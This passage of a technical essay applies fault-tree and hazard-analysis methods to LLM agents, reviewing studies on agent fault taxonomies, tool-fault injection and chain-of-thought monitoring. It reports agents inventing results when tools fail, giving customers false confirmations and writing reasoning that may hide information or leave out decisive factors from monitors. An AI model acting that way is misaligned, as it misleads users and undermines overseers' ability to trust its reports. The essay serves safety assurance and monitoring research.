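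FMEA and fault trees were developed for hardware, whose parts fail at random. Khlaaf considers them unsuitable for AI systems, whose failures are systematic and result from design problems. Methods that examine the whole system are more promising, but a general-purpose model has too many applications for anyone to assess them all. Aviation authorities avoid this problem by certifying a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, and they have no procedure for approving a generic vehicle.

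Khlaaf therefore extends the operational design domain from cars to AI systems in general. The assessor first chooses an application, such as health care, and a level of detail, then works through four more categories: the people involved, the part of the system where harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race or age, and assets such as data and money. The assessor records each hazard's source, trigger, possible effects and risk index, and recalculates the index after each round of countermeasures.

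One sample entry concerns a skin cancer classifier whose training data represent some groups poorly. The trigger is a patient whose skin isn't white, and the effect is a missed cancer. The path from too few trailer images to a collision is much the same. Another entry concerns people who suffer mental distress from labelling hateful text for training. A chain that starts from a wrong output would never include this entry, because the distress can happen before the model has produced anything.

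The method requires a lot of work. Even for one application, taking one main entry from each of the other four lists gives 8 × 6 × 19 × 7 = 6,384 combinations, although most need only a glance. The risk index is also weaker than it looks, because Khlaaf leaves estimating likelihoods outside the paper's scope. The skin-cancer entry, for example, is rated 2B, meaning critical and probable, but nothing supports the "probable".

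Fixing the use makes it possible to draw a chain. Suppose an airline has an agent that only looks up and changes reservations. Its service is correct when the stored reservation matches the customer's request and the agent's report matches the stored reservation. A fault in the booking tool might make the tool report success without saving a change. The agent's record of the conversation then contains a change that never happened, which is an error. The agent fails when it tells the customer she is booked for Tuesday. This failure is a hazard if she relies on that flight to reach a hospital appointment.

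Instructions alone don't keep a model to its purpose, however. *OffTopicEval* (2025) tested 20 open-weight models instructed to serve a single purpose and found that they often failed to refuse what it calls adaptive requests outside that purpose. The airline can restrict the agent's actions more firmly by giving it only the tools it needs for its purpose. An agent without access to payments can't make a payment, whatever a customer persuades the model to write, but it can still give the customer wrong advice about a visa.

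### Faults that developers found and fixed

Much of an agent is ordinary software, and faults in that software are easier to study. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) collected problem reports and corrections from 40 open-source Python projects, each with more than 1,000 stars on GitHub. They used keyword searches and a language model to narrow these to 13,602 items that appeared to concern faults. They then sampled 385 items, keeping each kind of project's share the same as in the whole collection. Two of the researchers examined every sampled item and developed the categories as they went.

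The result is a taxonomy of 34 types of fault in four groups.

| Part of the agent | Faults | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning and control | 86 | an agent keeps running because its stopping rule is wrong |
| Context and memory | 67 | a program expects a pair of values, receives nothing and crashes |
| Tools and outside services | 62 | an agent sends a search service arguments that it doesn't support |
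| Infrastructure | 155 | installation fails on Windows because a required library doesn't run there |

The most common symptoms were data that a component could not interpret (80 cases), interrupted runs (68) and unhandled exceptions (45). Among the root causes, 101 were mismatches between the form of data one component sent and what the next expected. Another 79 were "dependency drift", in which an outside library changed and the agent's code did not. The published counts add up to 370 faults, 352 symptoms and 361 root causes instead of 385 each, and the paper does not explain the difference.

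The chain from fault to failure fits these cases well, because in most of them a programmer could identify and correct the faulty code or setting. But Shah and colleagues kept only cases with evidence of a repair, as did the earlier taxonomy of faults in attention-based networks, so both samples favour faults that somebody could repair. Even the 48 faults in Shah and colleagues' "LLM interaction" category mainly concern the connection to the model, such as a wrong setting or a miscounted text length. Pandey and Singh (2026) met the same limit in *Failure Atlas*, a catalogue of failures in software that passes requests to language models. They reserved a layer for the model's own behaviour but found no case with a cause documented well enough to include.

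Shah and colleagues also surveyed 145 developers, about three quarters of them from industry. The developers rated the relevance of the fault types at an average of 3.97 on a scale from 1 to 5, and 122 said the taxonomy broadly matched their experience. One wanted a clearer place for cases in which "the LLM output looks correct but is logically wrong". Others said the taxonomy left out breakdowns in coordination between agents, and agents that keep calling services after finishing the task. The survey supports the categories as a vocabulary, but Shah and colleagues did not ask the developers whether one category causes another.

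### Why an association rule is weaker than a path

Shah and colleagues connected the three lists using association rules, which describe how often labels occur together. The confidence of a rule X → Y is the share of cases with X that also have Y. They kept rules with a confidence of at least 0.3. The table shows four of these rules, along with the reverse share (the share of cases with Y that also have X), calculated from the published counts.

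| Rule X → Y | Cases of X that have Y | Cases of Y that have X |
|---|---|---|
| Installation error → dependency drift | 26 of 28 (93%) | 26 of 79 (33%) |
| Faulty exception handling → unhandled exception | 18 of 27 (67%) | 18 of 45 (40%) |
| Odd agent behaviour → complex state management | 12 of 24 (50%) | 12 of 51 (24%) |
| Faulty call to the model → interrupted run | 10 of 28 (36%) | 10 of 68 (15%) |

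Such rules can save time. After a failed installation, it makes sense to check the library versions first. But the last rule is a poor guide to interrupted runs, because only 15 per cent of them came from a faulty call to the model.

Some rules are also nearly true by definition. The same researchers assigned all the labels, and "faulty exception handling" nearly means that an exception went unhandled. Linking the two explains as little as "misclassification by algorithm" did when the braking system mistook a road sign for a vehicle.

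For an assurance model, the missing cases matter more. If later steps masked a fault, probably nobody reported it, so it isn't in the sample. A fault tree needs the probability that an active fault leads to a failure, and nobody can calculate that from failures alone. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that their rules show co-occurrence, not causation, although they also call the rules propagation patterns.

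A propagation path specifies what passes from one component to the next, so an engineer can interrupt it and see whether the failure disappears. In an example from Pandey and Singh, two requests in the same conversation arrive almost together. The process handling each request reads the stored history, adds its own turn and writes the history back, and the second write erases the turn added by the first. The model then answers from an incomplete conversation, while the server reports success for both requests. Pandey and Singh reproduced the loss with a short program. If turns stop disappearing when the second request has to wait for the first, that confirms the path.

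*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) measured how often a wrong value gets through an agent to its answer. The experiment ran each task twice with the same model. In one run, a program replaced a single argument of the first tool call with a plausible wrong one, such as Manchester instead of London in a weather request. Over 1,085 pairs of runs with seven models, the share of wrong final answers was 52.4 per cent without the wrong argument and 74.5 per cent with it, an increase of 22 percentage points (uncertainty range 18 to 26).

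This figure could go into a fault tree, unlike the confidence of a rule. If 1 task in 1,000 met such a fault, the fault would add about 0.22 wrong answers per 1,000 tasks. But about 524 answers per 1,000 were wrong without any injected fault. This was partly because the test software did not show the models which arguments each tool required, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Still, a careful analysis of the tools can miss most of an agent's errors.

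The result also depends heavily on how the answers are graded. Gurram used a program that recalculated the correct results. When three language models instead judged the same pairs by comparing the answers with stored reference texts, the increase fell to 2.5 points. The reference texts only described the task, so the judges had no correct temperature to compare with the reported one.

### Breaking the tools on purpose

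Engineers can test the boundary between an agent and its tools by classical means because a tool, unlike the model, has a specification. They know what the tool should return, so they can substitute a wrong reply and watch what the agent does. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) apply the terms of the 2004 taxonomy directly and treat a tool's failure as an external fault for the agent. They placed a program between the agent and its tools, at the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common interface through which agents call tools. The program can alter, delay or withhold a tool's reply, or return an error message.

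To choose a realistic mix of faults, they classified 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public tool projects. About 66 per cent of the mix was error messages that recur on every call until somebody repairs the tool. The experiment combined two sizes of an open-weight model, three agent frameworks, 25 tasks and three repetitions. Each combination ran without the intermediate program, with the program passing everything through unchanged, and with faults switched on. This made 2 × 3 × 25 × 3 × 3 = 1,350 runs, 450 of them with faults.

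The average score for completing the task fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, but the agents finished 93 per cent of the runs that had faults, compared with 98 per cent when the program changed nothing. A monitor that checked only whether the agent had finished would therefore have detected little of the decline. In one case, an agent made no successful tool call, converted units from memory and scored 9.8 for fulfilling the task. A user could not have told that the result didn't come from the converter.

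The 120-billion-parameter model kept no greater share of its normal score than the 20-billion-parameter one, but the uncertainty is wide enough to hide a modest advantage for either. The framework seemed to matter more than model size, though Iannillo and colleagues call that evidence suggestive. A language model did the scoring, which is a weakness given Gurram's results. Only 9 of the 1,905 injected faults were temporary, so we can learn almost nothing from the experiment about brief disturbances. The mix of faults reflects how often people report each kind, not how often a tool fails per call, so it can't supply the probability of the basic event in a fault tree.

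Agents cope much better with faults that are easy to detect. In *AgentCheck* (2026), five agent configurations passed on average between 8.6 and 10 of 10 tests when a tool failed to execute properly, depending on the kind of fault. When the tool returned bad data, they passed between 4.2 and 5.2. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) points out that a silent fault, such as a shortened result, gives the agent no error message to react to. Agents sometimes invented results even when they did get an error message.

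The airline's agent could have discovered the booking tool's false report by reading the reservation again. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, examined when agents obtain such counterevidence. They injected four kinds of fault into simulated shop and airline systems, in 1,191 runs with five agent configurations. For each run they compared two moments:

T_E < T_S

T_E is when evidence against the false information reaches the agent, and T_S is when the agent first uses that information, for instance in a reply to the customer. If T_E comes first, the agent has a chance to avoid the mistake.

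In 44 runs, the agent accepted the false information and the counterevidence appeared at some point. In 17 of them it appeared before the agent first used the false information, and in 27 it appeared afterwards. An evaluation that counted all 44 as disregard of contrary evidence would misclassify those 27. The right repair depends on this order. If the agent replies before checking, the airline can add ordinary code that reads the reservation back before every confirmation. If the agent already has the correct reservation and still reports the wrong one, another reading won't help, and the code has to compare the agent's reply with the reservation.

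### What a model writes about its reasoning

The model lies between the tool's reply and the agent's answer, and its activations have no specified correct values. But many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and an engineer might hope to read this text as a log of the model's internal state.

The agent's text is at least part of its state, because the model continues from what it has already written. A false sentence in that text is therefore an error in the sense of the 2004 taxonomy. Iannillo and colleagues could recognise such errors because they had injected the faults themselves. In one task, a tool was permanently unavailable, but the agent blamed the format of its request in four successive rounds of planning. In another, the agent wrote that the data might be out of reach and that it could stop, but it kept trying. So the reasoning can contain a wrong diagnosis, or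 a right one that has no effect on behaviour.

Reasoning without a visible mistake is harder to interpret. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026), a model may justify an answer after reaching it in some other way. The reasoning text may also support the computation without describing it, or carry information in a hidden code. Researchers cannot compare the text with the computation directly, so they test the model's behaviour. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) uses two tests. One measures whether the reasoning helps a second model predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The other changes something that alters the answer, then checks whether a monitor can detect that influence from the reasoning alone.

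The evidence so far is mixed. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews a study in which models trained to reason described their reasoning much more faithfully than other models did, but the study tested only one kind of misleading hint. Other work in the same review found that a model can seem faithful and still leave out a factor that decided its answer. Results vary with the model and the task. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* finds that no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests.

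In an assurance model, the written reasoning therefore counts as a monitor. A team can measure what share of each class of error it reveals, as it would for a check on the detector's output. A mention of a failed tool is a good reason to stop the agent, but the team can rely on the absence of any reported problem only as far as the measured coverage allows.

### One use at a time, or another kind of argument?

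Khlaaf argues that a fixed use restores what is needed to draw the chain, and the airline's agent supports this view. Failure is defined for that agent, engineers can inject faults into its tools, and the airline knows how a false confirmation can affect a customer. A hospital that adopts the same model has to repeat the analysis for its own tools and hazards, much as the motorway team has to re-examine its case before the car drives at night.

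*ARGOS* (2026) takes the opposite view of robots that follow instructions in everyday language. A hazard analysis usually starts from a list of functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", but the paper argues that this fails when a user's instruction creates the behaviour on the spot. A robot might navigate and lift safely in every test, then carry hot oil past a small child because somebody asked for the pan. The paper proposes deriving safety requirements from combinations of attributes instead. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) also moves away from component faults, and applies methods such as STPA to a company's internal use of the advanced AI it develops.

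The two sides disagree about how often anyone can hold the use fixed. The airline can do so for its agent's actions, because it decides which tools the agent has. A personal assistant with a web browser and access to all of its owner's files has no comparable limit, since its purpose is whatever the owner asks for next. Khlaaf's comparison with aircraft implies that nobody should try to approve such a system for every use at once. But people already use general assistants for unlisted tasks, which a safety argument limited to listed uses doesn't cover.

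For these systems, it seems more promising to base the assurance argument on limits that hold for every request. The assistant may have no access to the bank account, for example, or may need a person's approval before it deletes anything. The chain is useful again because an approval step is ordinary software with a specification, and it can have faults. In Shah and colleagues' survey, a developer reported workflows that failed to enforce such checks. An engineer can add that fault to a fault tree, inject it and measure which actions get through without approval.

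Limits on actions do not prevent harm from text alone, though. The invented court ruling breaks no access rule, and the lawyer may still submit it to a judge.
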